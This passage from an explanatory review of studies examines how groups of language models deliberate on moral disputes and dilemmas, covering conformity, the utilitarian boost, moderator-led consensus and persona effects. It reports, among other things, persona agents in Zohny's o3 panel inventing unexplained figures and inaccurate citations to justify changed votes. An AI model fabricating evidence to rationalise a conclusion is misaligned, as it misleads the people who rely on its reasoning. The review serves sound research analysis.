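The researchers also changed the models' goals in the simultaneous exchanges. Leaving out the goals had no effect on how often the models revised their verdicts, so the usual warning against changing a verdict just to agree does not explain why GPT-4.1 revised so rarely.

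The researchers then tried two other instructions. The balanced instruction made consensus as important as the correct answer. It let models change their verdicts "for the sake of consensus, if it seems reasonable", but not to a verdict they thought was blatantly wrong. The adversarial instruction told each model to make convincing its opponent its top priority. The table shows the percentage of disputes on which the models never agreed.

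| Pair | Original instruction | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 18.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4 | 7.3 | 23.9 |

In every pair, the models revised their verdicts less and failed to agree more often under the adversarial instruction. This fits the classroom research, where pupils who had to persuade a partner conceded less than pupils who had to agree with one. The models still agreed on 76 to 85 per cent of disputes. They were free to change their verdicts, and they often began with the same one.

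All three models revised more under the balanced instruction. GPT-4.1 showed the largest increase, though it remained much less flexible than the other two. By Sachdeva and van Nuenen's own figures, agreement rose in both pairs that included GPT-4.1, although they write that it did not rise and suggest that the models moved to different verdicts without converging. Between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, failures to agree fell by more than half. Claude and Gemini failed to agree slightly more often, but the rise from 115 to 129 disputes could easily be chance.

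The models' behavior under the original instruction may explain this pattern. GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict, so a small push to compromise removed an obstacle to agreement. Claude and Gemini were already revising often, and further revision gave them more chances to switch verdicts without arriving at the same one.

Prediction 3 from the human experiments was that panels told to agree would do so more often but examine their verdicts less thoroughly. Two of the three pairs did agree more often when told to. The researchers did not measure how thoroughly the models examined each dispute, so the extra agreement could reflect either closer attention to each other's arguments or less scrutiny.

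### Do models that agree share the same values?

To test whether the models' reasons also became more alike, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication, and empathy and understanding. They calculated the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the number of distinct values across both. For example, if each explanation has five values and they share three, the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43.

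The models' explanations were more alike when their verdicts matched, with average similarity between 0.42 and 0.48, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 when they disagreed. The next table covers exchanges that began with disagreement.

| Pair | Later agreed: first round | Later agreed: last round | Never agreed: first round | Never agreed: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
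| Claude and Gemini | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

These values look low partly because the labelling is imprecise. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same explanations twice, its two sets of labels had a similarity of only 0.64. Its labels had a similarity of 0.55 with GPT-5's and 0.53 with one researcher's. A similarity of 0.45 between two different explanations is therefore fairly close.

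Sachdeva and van Nuenen see a strong link between agreeing on a verdict and agreeing on values. When they changed their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty, while GPT-4.1 most often took up empathy and understanding from its partner. Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat these shifts as a rough guide to which values were most convincing.

A simpler explanation is that a model that changes its verdict has to give reasons for the new one, and the same verdict calls for similar reasons. Anyone who decides that the man need not go to Disneyland will probably mention his right to decide how to spend his money. The figures support this explanation, because in every pair the average similarity in values across all agreements was at least as high as the similarity in agreements reached by discussion. So models that agreed in the first round, before reading each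 other's answers, shared at least as many values as models that agreed after discussion.

Another experiment also suggests that the values the models cited did not drive their verdicts. The researchers told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding. The share of GPT-4.1's messages that cited this value rose from about a quarter to nearly half, and the shares for the other two models rose less. Yet the length of the exchanges and the rate at which the models revised their verdicts stayed largely the same.

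### DeepSeek and Llama

The researchers ran another 15,000 exchanges that paired open models, which anyone can download, with the original three. DeepSeek-V3.2 resembled GPT-4.1 in some ways. It blamed the other party in about 91 per cent of disputes and seldom changed its verdict, with an odds ratio for inertia of about 9.9.

But it did not follow other models when it answered after them. Its odds ratio for conformity within a round was about 0.5, so if it had a 50 per cent chance of giving a verdict, that chance would fall to 33 per cent if another model had just given the same one. Firm models therefore do not generally share GPT-4.1's tendency to defer when answering later. A panel's designer would need to test each model in each position, because how a model behaves when all answer simultaneously does not predict what it will do when it answers second.

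The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, only in simultaneous exchanges. The 8-billion-parameter version revised its verdict in 45 per cent of disputes, more than any other model. It also failed to agree with its partner in 28 to 31 per cent, against 8 to 15 per cent for the 70-billion version. It often changed its verdict without moving closer to its partner's, so its revision rate alone would be a misleading measure of open-mindedness.

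Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge that newer models, which reason before they answer, had already surpassed the models they tested, so their findings may not apply to the newer ones. Reasoning first could weaken inertia if a model reconsiders the dispute each round, or strengthen it if the model uses the reasoning to defend its earlier answer.

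## Groups of models on dilemmas of sacrifice

When two models disagreed about the everyday disputes, the less firm one usually changed its verdict. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, grouped copies of the same model, so no member was firmer than another. After discussion, the copies still became more willing to accept harming one person to benefit several. Psychologists had already found this change in human groups and named it the utilitarian boost.

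### Six rounds of discussion and a private rating

The main dilemmas come from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who divided them into two kinds. In a personal dilemma, someone harms a person directly, as when a doctor who knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease considers poisoning him. In an impersonal dilemma, the harm is less direct. The doctor might instead press a hospital override that automatically ends the patient's life.

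Keshmirian and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. A model working alone wrote a private argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. In the group condition, two or three copies of a model took turns in an open exchange of six rounds, with no assigned sides. The researchers instructed them to aim for a group consensus and to adjust their opinion if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

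In one published discussion, an enemy doctor intends to perform a fatal experiment on one of a parent's two children and lets the parent choose which. If the parent refuses, the doctor will experiment on both. The first copy rates choosing a child at 2. The second agrees with most of its reasoning but puts more weight on the coercion, and gives a 3. The next ten ratings are one 4, four 5s and five 6s, in that order. The private ratings are 7 and 6.

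Coercion is a good reason to judge the parent less harshly, but both copies have mentioned it by the end of the first round, and most later messages repeat it. The second copy repeatedly suggests that the scores "might still underestimate the complexity of the situation". Complexity doesn't favor a higher score over a lower one, yet the scores only go up. The copies had also agreed on 5 before they moved to 6, so a tendency to agree cannot by itself explain the final increases.

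### How far the ratings moved

Over all six models and both kinds of dilemma, the shift from solo to group was 0.31 on the log-odds scale. In personal dilemmas it was 0.59, and in impersonal ones there was no significant change. If β is the shift and k is any point on the scale, the statistical model assumes that:

odds of a group rating above k = e^β × odds of a solo rating above k

For personal dilemmas, discussion multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.81 (e^0.594). The next table applies this to an invented set of solo ratings.

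| Chance of a rating of at least | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80% | 55% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| After discussion | 88% | 69% | 49% | 31% | 17% | 5% |

The average rating rises from 3.0 to 3.6, which would rarely turn a firm no into a yes. The increase matters more if someone uses a cut-off to decide, because the chance of a rating on the approving side of the scale rises from one in five to nearly one in three.

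The models differed a good deal when the researchers estimated the shift for each one separately.

| Model | Shift (log-odds) | Odds ratio | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 36% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 31% |

GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. For the six models together, pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly in personal dilemmas.

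The published standard errors are probably too small. Copies in the same discussion give their final ratings after reading the same messages, so their ratings are not independent, and the statistical model has no term for this. The personal shift is nearly twelve times its standard error and would probably still be significant after a correction, but some of the weaker results below might not be.

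The boost also depends on the questionnaire. It was large (2.12) on dilemmas taken from historical events, which included both killing and lesser harms. But on a set that compared harmful acts with harmful omissions, such as not telling a friend about a partner's betrayal, Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting of the acts (−1.23) and GPT-4.1 groups less accepting of the omissions (−1.92). "More utilitarian" is therefore a fair description of the groups' shift on the personal dilemmas, but too broad for their moral outlook as a whole.

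### Consequences, norms or inaction?

Someone might become readier to sacrifice one person for several because they care more about the result, because they care less about the rule against harming people, or because they are less reluctant to act at all. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues developed the CNI model to tell these apart. It has three quantities:

- C, sensitivity to consequences, is the chance that a person decides by asking which option does more good
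- N, sensitivity to norms, is the chance that someone who has not decided by consequences follows the moral rule
- I, preference for inaction, is the chance that someone who has done neither declines to act

In a case of sacrifice, acting does more good but breaks the rule. The chance that a person chooses to act is then:

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

This chance goes up if C rises, if N falls or if I falls, so researchers cannot tell from sacrifice cases alone which has changed. Suppose C is 0.2 and both N and I are 0.5. Raising C to 0.36, lowering N to 0.2 or lowering I to 0.2 would each increase the chance by the same amount. Researchers also need three other kinds of case, in which consequences and rules line up differently, because these changes would have different effects there.

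| Chance of choosing to act | At the start | C rises | N falls | I falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting does more good but breaks the rule | 40% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Acting does more good and follows the rule | 80% | 84% | 68% | 92% |
| Acting does less good and breaks the rule | 20% | 16% | 32% | 32% |
| Acting does less good but follows the rule | 60% | 48% | 48% | 72% |

Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) used the CNI model on human groups and attributed the boost entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. The groups' respect for norms and reluctance to act stayed about the same. In an earlier human study, *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found that the boost came with lower anxiety. They suggested that sharing responsibility reduces the stress of deciding to harm someone. The two explanations may be compatible, since a calmer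 person might find it easier to think about consequences.

A model bears no responsibility in the ordinary sense that it could share with a group, but its wording did change in groups. An automatic classifier picked disgust as the main emotion in 39 per cent of solo arguments and 19 per cent of group arguments, while the neutral share rose from 37 to 51 per cent. This is weak evidence of anything like relief, because by the sixth round the copies have described the horror of the case many times and may have stopped repeating it.

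Keshmirian and colleagues gave the models the same four kinds of case. Across all six models, group ratings rose significantly only in cases where acting does more good and also follows the rule, and there only barely (p = 0.045). They take this as a sign of greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. That inference is shaky because, as the table shows, a weaker preference for inaction also raises acceptance in these cases. Greater sensitivity to consequences should raise acceptance in the sacrifice cases too, but the pooled ratings there did not rise significantly, so the test did not reproduce the shift it was meant to explain.

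The change was limited to the personal dilemma, which also looks more like a weaker aversion to direct harm than a greater concern for consequences. The patient dies and the others live whether the doctor uses poison or the override, so a group that cared more about results should have become more accepting of both.

The effect varied by model. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only in the sacrifice cases. Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting in those cases, but they became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes too, which closer attention to consequences would not explain. In the poster for the paper, Keshmirian and colleagues describe Gemma 3 as utilitarian only within moral norms, Qwen3 and QwQ as inclined towards acting, and Qwen2.5 as largely unaffected outside personal dilemmas. The boost may therefore have different causes across the six models.

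One proposed cause is greater impartiality, but the paper is inconsistent about whether impartiality rose or fell. The researchers measured how much the models agreed with two kinds of statement, some calling for equal concern for everyone and others accepting harm as a means to a good end. According to the text, groups agreed more with equal concern. But the published estimates for individual models show no significant increase in that agreement, and a very large decrease for Llama 3.3 (−5.36). They also show that five of the six models accepted harm more in groups. If the signs were reversed by mistake, groups became more impartial but less willing to use harm as a means, which would fit poorly with the boost. As published, the result cannot support either explanation.

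### Mixing models and moral outlooks

The groups described so far contained copies of one model, but Keshmirian and colleagues also tried other combinations. On their poster, the shift from solo to group was 0.29 upward for pairs of identical models, 0.30 downward for pairs of different models, and 1.40 upward for pairs of unequal size. If a solo model had a 20 per cent chance of giving a rating above some point, these shifts would change that chance to about 25, 16 and 50 per cent.

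The abstract of the paper's final version confirms that some combinations strengthen the boost and others weaken it, but gives no figures. Sources disagree on the direction of the effect for unequal sizes, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it. The poster lists 1.40 among its group-minus-solo contrasts, which means a rise, but Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, an unsigned summary of the paper, describes a reversal away from utilitarian judgements. The poster deserves more trust because it is the researchers' own work.

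Diversity does not seem to be enough to protect a panel from the boost. Models of unequal size also differ from each other, and they had the largest boost in the poster's figures. A simpler possibility is that the result depends on which model changes its position. Alone, GPT-4.1 gave personal dilemmas an average rating of 2.66, the lowest of the six models, and QwQ gave 3.56, the highest. If GPT-4.1 kept its position in a discussion with QwQ, as it did with Claude and Gemini when the models answered at the same time, the pair's average would fall. If QwQ kept its position, the average would rise. To test this, researchers would need to report each pairing separately, along with how far each model moved.

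The researchers also instructed some copies to reason from duties, as deontologists, and others to reason as utilitarians. Pairs of deontologists became more utilitarian between the first round and the joint judgement (+0.38), while mixed pairs became less utilitarian (−0.32).

The first of these results may arise simply because two copies told to reason from duties will tend to start near the bottom of the scale, where they have more room to go up than down. In the second, the deontologist must have moved less than the other copy, because their average would have stayed the same if they had met halfway. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest mixing outlooks to undo the boost. This might work, but the choice of outlooks also partly determines which way the verdict moves. The same difficulty arises when each model plays someone affected by the decision.

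### Five models and a car with failed brakes

In Todorov, Müller and colleagues' *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, five different models discussed dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. A car's brakes fail, and it must swerve or stay on course, with different victims depending on the choice. The original experiment collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. On average, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

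The five models first voted privately on each of 1,000 dilemmas. If they disagreed, each could read all the votes and reasons, and they spoke in random order for up to five rounds. They agreed in the first vote on 364 dilemmas and after discussion on another 583, for a consensus rate of 94.7 per cent. After adjusting for the model and the type of dilemma, the odds of a model changing its vote were about 27 times as high if it started in the minority as if it started in the majority.

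To compare the models with people, Todorov and colleagues estimated how much each of nine features affected the decision. The effect of species, for instance, is the rise in the chance of being spared when the potential victims are humans rather than animals, averaged over the other features. They then took the average absolute gap between the models' effects and the human ones:

distance = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |m₉ − h₉|) / 9

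Here m is the effect for the models and h is the effect for people, so a distance of 0 means the two effects match on every feature.

| | Private votes | After discussion | Dilemmas on which it changed its vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.277 | 0.315 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.111 | 0.320 | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.373 | 0.308 | 26.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.310 | 0.315 | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek | 0.313 | 0.305 | 12.1% |
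| All private votes pooled, then the group decision | 0.209 | 0.315 | |

Todorov and colleagues emphasise the last row and conclude that discussion moved the models away from human preferences by replacing graded judgements with simple rules, such as always saving humans.

Part of that change comes from the method of comparison. The pooled figure averages five sets of votes, so opposite departures from the human pattern cancel out. On species, the private effects ranged from 0.14 for Llama to 1.00 for Grok, and their average came within 0.03 of the human figure although both of those models were far from it. A group makes one choice per dilemma, so its decisions involve no such averaging. If three of five models always saved the humans and the other two never did, 60 per cent of the pooled votes would be for saving them, but a majority vote would save them every time, even without discussion.

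Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem. The five individual models' average distance from people rose from 0.277 to 0.313, about a third of the increase in the last row. Qwen accounts for all of this rise. It began closest to people, was most often in the minority and changed its vote most often. The other four together ended very slightly closer to people than they started. A majority vote on the private answers would be a better baseline for the group decision, and it can be calculated from the existing votes.

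Matching human preferences is also a questionable goal. Species accounted for more than a third of the total increase in distance from those preferences, because after discussion the models almost always saved humans over animals, which people do less consistently. Many readers will think the models' rule is better. Todorov and colleagues decline to call the group decisions morally worse and point out that the human figures come from people deciding alone. Nobody knows what five people would choose after discussing the same dilemmas.

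All five models put more weight on the number of lives after discussion, even though these dilemmas are impersonal. Llama's effect for this feature rose from 0.39 to 0.91. This seems to conflict with Keshmirian and colleagues, who found no boost in impersonal dilemmas, but the groups had different starting points. Llama joined models that already gave much more weight to numbers, and groups of identical copies had no such majority to join.

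Majority influence cannot explain the boost in personal dilemmas either. The six models' solo ratings averaged between 2.66 and 3.56, on the disapproving side of neutral. If discussion exaggerated the view most copies began with, it should have made them disapprove more, but they disapproved less.

### A mistake, or a correction?

Favouring sacrifice does not by itself make the boost an error, because even on Ross's account another duty can outweigh the strict duty not to injure people. The parent who gives up one child to save the other has a serious defence, stronger than that of the doctor who poisons a patient. A group that raised its rating of the parent's act but not the doctor's might be judging better than any of its members did alone. Raising both ratings equally would be harder to defend.

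The boost could also correct excessive caution. Developers train models to avoid endorsing harm, and Keshmirian and colleagues expected this safety training to make them especially sensitive to direct, active harm. A single model might give a low rating because the case contains killing, and only consider the details when another copy raises them. If so, ratings should rise with the number of people saved and stay low where the harm achieves nothing. Llama's greater acceptance of the worst outcomes counts against this reading, at least for that model. The averages for whole sets of dilemmas don't show whether the other models' ratings rose selectively or regardless of the details.

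A third explanation is that the instructions caused the boost. Only the groups were asked to reach consensus. This may discourage a copy from resisting when another proposes a higher number, though it doesn't obviously favor higher numbers, since identical copies could agree on 2 as easily as on 6. The copies were also asked for a detailed contribution in every round, even after they agreed. In the discussion about the two children, they often contributed another reason for leniency.

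The solo model also gets only one attempt, whereas a group of three writes 18 messages before its final ratings. To test whether the extra thinking matters, Keshmirian and colleagues had a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own argument. They describe this test in their poster but don't give the outcome. According to the Papernotes summary, the boost disappeared, which would suggest that it depends on another participant's messages. But that summary contradicts the poster on pairs of unequal size, so its account of this result also needs confirmation.

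The best control would vary group work and the request for consensus separately, with some models working alone, others in groups, and half of each asked for consensus. Models working alone could be told that they are preparing for a group decision. Every model would write the same number of messages and give a private rating at the end. If ratings rose in groups even without the request, the request could not be the whole cause. If they rose only with it, a developer could remove much of the increase by deleting the sentence that asks for consensus.

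The existing discussions allow an easier check. The copy that speaks first has read the group prompt but no messages. If its first rating is higher than the same model's solo ratings, the prompt has had an effect before discussion begins. If the two match, the shift must come later, and the researchers could look for the messages after which the ratings rise.

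## Agents that speak for stakeholders and a moderator who combines their demands

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had each copy speak for someone with a stake in the decision, whereas the copies in the earlier discussions considered each sacrifice from the outside. They asked a separate model, the moderator, to write a proposal that all the copies could accept. Of the debates that reached a final vote, 95 per cent ended in unanimous agreement.

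An agent in this procedure is assigned a standpoint but not a side, because it may accept any proposal. The procedure resembles negotiation, another of Walton and Krabbe's dialogue types, in which parties with conflicting interests look for terms they can all accept.

### Five rounds about a whistleblower

Cooper and Velásquez used five scenarios that set stakeholders against each other. One is about a whistleblower in the drug industry and includes the role of a senior colleague. In a made-up version of this case, an employee finds that the colleague left serious side effects out of a trial report and must decide whether to tell the regulator.

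In each debate, three copies of one model play the person who formally decides, the party most affected and a third party. Here these roles could be the employee, the colleague and a patient who takes the drug.

- Round 0: Each agent writes a statement in five parts. It describes who it is, who else has a stake, what each action would lead to at least two steps ahead, what remains uncertain, and what it would do.
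- Round 1: The agents rebut each other. The colleague might object that the side effects were too rare to report, and the patient that nobody asked the people taking the drug.
- Round 2: Each agent restates its position. The moderator reads all three and writes a synthesis, for instance that the employee should tell the company's safety board and go to the regulator if the board does nothing within a month.
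- Round 3: Each agent accepts the synthesis, accepts it with changes or rejects it. The employee might ask for protection from dismissal, the colleague for a chance to explain first, and the patient for an immediate warning to doctors.
- Round 4: The moderator writes a new proposal that addresses all three requests, and each agent votes yes or no.

The researchers reached this procedure in steps and reported how often all three agents agreed under each design.

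| Design | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents choose from a fixed list of actions and rebut each other | 6% |
| Agents may also propose actions of their own | 9% |
| The moderator shows the agents a synthesis for comment | 0% |
| The moderator revises the proposal and the agents vote yes or no | 95% |

Letting the agents propose actions beyond the given options changed what they said much more than how often they agreed. They proposed new actions in 73 per cent of their final answers, and the moderator found a coherent synthesis in 82 per cent of debates. But the moderator had not yet shown the agents the synthesis, so they had little chance to agree on it.

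In the third design, no agent rejected the synthesis, but each wanted a different change. Cooper and Velásquez report that at least two of the three agents converged in every debate, though the three never reached full consensus. These results are consistent only if accepting with changes counts as partial agreement but not as full consensus. The full-consensus rate therefore doesn't distinguish three agents who each want one small amendment from three who reject the whole plan.

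### Seventy-eight of 82, or of 100?

The 95 per cent figure represents unanimous votes in 78 of 82 debates. The researchers began 100 debates, half with GPT-5.4 nano and half with GPT-4o, but 18 produced no synthesis and never reached the vote. The unanimous votes make up 78 per cent of all 100. Some of the 18 may have agreed earlier. If the 18 include all the debates that reached consensus under the second design, the total rises to about 87 per cent.

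The 18 missing debates seem to have depended more on the moderator than on any deep conflict between the agents that made them hard to settle. In a second test, the researchers replaced the original moderator, GPT-4o mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the 50 debates between copies of GPT-5.4 nano. All 50 reached a vote and 44 (88 per cent) ended in unanimous agreement, compared with 40 and 36 under the original moderator. In the hospital allocation scenario, the number of debates reaching a vote rose from four of ten to all ten, and all ten ended in unanimous agreement.

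### A better proposal or fewer answers?

In the fourth design, unlike the third, the moderator rewrote the proposal and the agents could no longer accept it with changes. Cooper and Velásquez credit the rewriting with the jump from 0 to 95 per cent, but no design in this table made only one of these two changes, so the loss of that option could also explain some or all of the jump.

| | Agents may ask for changes | Agents vote yes or no |
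|---|---|---|
| First synthesis | 0% | not tested |
| Revised proposal | not tested | 95% |

A yes-or-no vote on the first synthesis would have been the more useful of the two, because it would have shown how much the rewriting raised the rate of agreement. None of the agents rejected that synthesis when they could ask for changes instead, but the published results don't show how many would have accepted it if forced to choose. The rewriting could therefore account for anything from none of the increase, if all of them would have accepted, to the whole increase, if none would have.

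The revised proposals addressed an average of 2.98 of the agents' three requests. Because the moderator addressed nearly every request, there are almost no debates in which to check whether agents refuse more often when it ignores them. Agents may also ask for changes partly out of habit. If they could give the same three answers to a revised proposal and still asked for amendments, however well it met their earlier requests, the 95 per cent would be largely due to the lack of that option.

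Cooper and Velásquez also take a yes vote as evidence that the agent has revised its position, but an agent can vote yes because the proposal has changed. For example, the patient's agent may ask for a warning to doctors and vote yes once the proposal includes one, without changing its position. It would be better evidence if an agent accepted something it had opposed and gave a reason it had not considered earlier.

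### The agents that still refused

Only four of the 246 individual votes were refusals, all from copies of GPT-5.4 nano. Three came from the agent speaking for the senior colleague in the whistleblower scenario. The other came from the agent speaking for a future pedestrian in a scenario about an engineer working on self-driving cars. Cooper and Velásquez explain that in these debates, meeting one party's request directly harmed another's interests. In the whistleblower scenario, a report to the regulator could end the colleague's career, whatever safeguards came with it.

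They interpret a refusal as a position that no proposal can accommodate. The test with the other moderator makes this doubtful. The number of debates that fell short of agreement went from three to two in the whistleblower case and from one to four in the self-driving car case, although the agents' earlier statements were the same. Numbers this small could change by chance, but a refusal may also mean only that this moderator did not find terms the agent would accept.

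In practice, the researchers would have the moderator handle most objections and pass the remaining refusals to a human. This works only if the agents refuse when they should. Copies of GPT-4o accepted all 42 proposals put to them, including those in the whistleblower scenario, where a real colleague facing dismissal might be less willing to agree. A human supervisor would therefore have had nothing to review.

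The agents can also agree unanimously on a bad compromise. If all three agree to give the company a month to investigate, the colleague gets a hearing and the employee gets protection, but patients go on taking the drug. On Ross's account, the duty not to injure them might outweigh the other claims, even if every agent accepts the delay. The setup also gives one agent to the colleague and only one to all the patients together.

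### What "combined convergence" counts

Cooper and Velásquez repeated the experiment on 30 everyday moral problems from the DailyDilemmas collection, running each one once with GPT-5.4 nano and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report 100 per cent "combined convergence" in these 60 debates.

In 22 debates, the agents agreed before the moderator had to revise anything. The other 38 went to the final vote, and 35 of those were unanimous, which makes 57 unanimous debates out of 60, or 95 per cent. The remaining three count as convergence only on a looser standard, such as agreement between two of the three agents, and the researchers do not define convergence. They report that no proposal was rejected, so in those three debates an agent may have given an unclear answer rather than voted no.

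A later comparison in the same paper produced much less agreement. The researchers kept the five rounds, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as moderator and compared three versions of the agents' instructions on 30 other cases from DailyDilemmas, with 60 debates per version. The agents reached full consensus in the final round in 52 per cent of debates with the five-part statements, 63 per cent with only an ordinary instruction to think step by step, and 32 per cent with a step-by-step prompt that the researchers had tuned to bring out more stakeholders and uncertainties.

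Part of the gap between 52 and 95 per cent comes from the denominator. The paper counts 126 final votes with the five-part statements, three from each of 42 debates. If only those debates voted, the 31 unanimous results make up 74 per cent. Another 12 votes contained no clear yes or no. Even so, the agents agreed less often than in the main experiment, although both experiments gave them a revised proposal and a forced choice. Neither feature guarantees consensus, and the five-part statement does not produce it, since agents without it agreed more often.

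The three versions also differed in who refused. The tuned prompt produced 38 refusals, 42 per cent of them from the agent making the decision. The five-part statements produced five refusals, three of them from the outside adviser, whose job includes pointing out breaches of principle. Cooper and Velásquez think this dissent came from the right agent, but acknowledge that five refusals are too few to be sure.

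### Does it matter what character a model plays?

The roles in these debates fixed each agent's relation to the case but not its age, politics or temperament. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied those traits in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*. They built 500 personas from six traits (age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality) and had models judge 131 relationship disputes from the same Reddit forum as the earlier everyday cases. They kept only disputes in which equal numbers of people had blamed the narrator and the other party.

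Each persona rated the blame from 1 (strongly on the narrator) to 5 (strongly on the others). Political ideology and personality had the strongest effects on the ratings. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most. Social class made no significant difference to GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick all leaned towards blaming the narrator whichever persona they played, while Qwen3 more often blamed the others.

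The personality effects are hard to interpret because of how the researchers described the traits. The prompt for high openness includes "your views are liberal", and the one for low openness mentions conservative views, so the two prompts also differ in politics. The prompt for low agreeableness begins "You are a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness". If a model with this prompt rarely reaches agreement, it may only be following instructions.

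The researchers then paired personas that disagreed and let them exchange arguments for up to five rounds. They told each agent that it could keep or change its rating, and that "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency". Libertarian personas reached consensus more often than authoritarian ones, and open or agreeable personas more often than closed or disagreeable ones.

Liu and colleagues measured persuasion by counting how often an agreement matched the agent's own first rating. An agent can score well by arguing well or by refusing to move until its partner gives way. Personas low in openness and agreeableness scored well but had trouble reaching agreement, and stubbornness explains both results better than persuasiveness does.

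The models also became more confident in their ratings, whether or not they had changed them. The probability a model assigned to its chosen rating rose from about 76 per cent before the exchange to about 99 per cent at the end. People had split evenly on these disputes, so a panel's confidence after discussion is poor evidence that the case is clear.

In one of the smaller experiments, the most relevant to stakeholder agents, the researchers compared the ratings a model gave as an outside observer with those it gave when told to imagine being the narrator or the narrator's opponent.

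| Standpoint | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted the blame to the other party. When they judged as outside observers, no persona group averaged above 3 with either model, but both models went above 3 when they spoke as the narrator. Which party an agent speaks for can therefore matter more than the character it plays. This partiality is useful for putting each party's case strongly, but it makes a panel's verdict depend on which parties are represented.

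### Six personas and 32 ventilators

In *Simulating Ethics*, Hazem Zohny (2025), a researcher at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, describes ADEPT, a system in which OpenAI's o3 model plays six members of an ethics panel. A text file for each persona sets out its guiding principle, the questions it asks, how it decides and which arguments it must avoid. The personas make opening statements, answer each other and vote in a secret ballot. Zohny changed which personas were on the panel and kept everything else the same.

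In the test case, an English health authority expects 58 patients to need ventilators within 72 hours and has only 32. The panel has to recommend one of four rules:

- reallocation: give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if a patient gets much worse
- tie-break lottery: rank patients by their chance of survival, and if two tie for the last ventilator, hold a lottery that gives an extra ticket to people from deprived areas and front-line staff
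- no reallocation: allocate once by chance of survival, and never take a ventilator away to give it to someone else
- essential workers: follow the reallocation rule, but give essential workers an extra point

The first panel included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. The second replaced them with a deontologist and a legal arbiter.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
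| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reallocation | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reallocation | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | No reallocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | |
| Deontologist | | No reallocation |
| Legal arbiter | | Tie-break lottery |

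The lottery won by four votes to two on both panels, but with different supporters. Three of the four personas who sat on both panels changed their votes, although according to the paper's abstract all four changed their final positions. In the second panel, the legal arbiter argued that English law does not support taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The nurse, who had defended reallocation as the way to save the most lives, now objected to removing a ventilator from a patient who was benefiting.

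The consequentialist's change is the strangest. In the first panel, it calculated that reallocation would save six to nine more people and that this outweighed the harm to staff by about six to one. In the second, it assigned numbers to lost public trust, lawsuits and staff leaving, and calculated that the lottery was better. Zohny points out that it never explained where the new figures came from, and calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient". The care ethicist also invented some of its evidence, supporting its case with inaccurate citations.

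In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny writes that the nurse switched once the legal adviser explained the consequences. That is plausible, but he ran each panel only once, at a setting that makes o3's answers vary. The nurse might have switched in a second run of the first panel. Repeating each panel 20 times would show how much the votes change when the membership stays the same.

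The matching result is not much evidence that the policy is robust, either. If the four continuing personas had kept their first votes, the lottery would still have led the second panel with three votes, while reallocation would have had two and no reallocation one. Zohny also suggests that o3 may lean towards solutions that seem fair or uncontroversial. Because o3 played all six personas, such a lean could affect every vote. Using different models for the personas might reduce this effect, although mixed groups have their own biases.

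The wording of the options may have helped the lottery as well. Its supporters praised it for not taking ventilators away from patients, but the rule doesn't mention withdrawal. If they hadn't assumed that the lottery ruled it out, the lottery would have lost its main advantage over reallocation. The personas could not ask the author what the rule meant before voting, as a human committee probably would have.

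### Acceptance and consent

Cooper and Velásquez warn that agreement between their agents "is not stakeholder consent". Nobody had asked a real employee, colleague or patient, and agreeing has no consequences for an agent.

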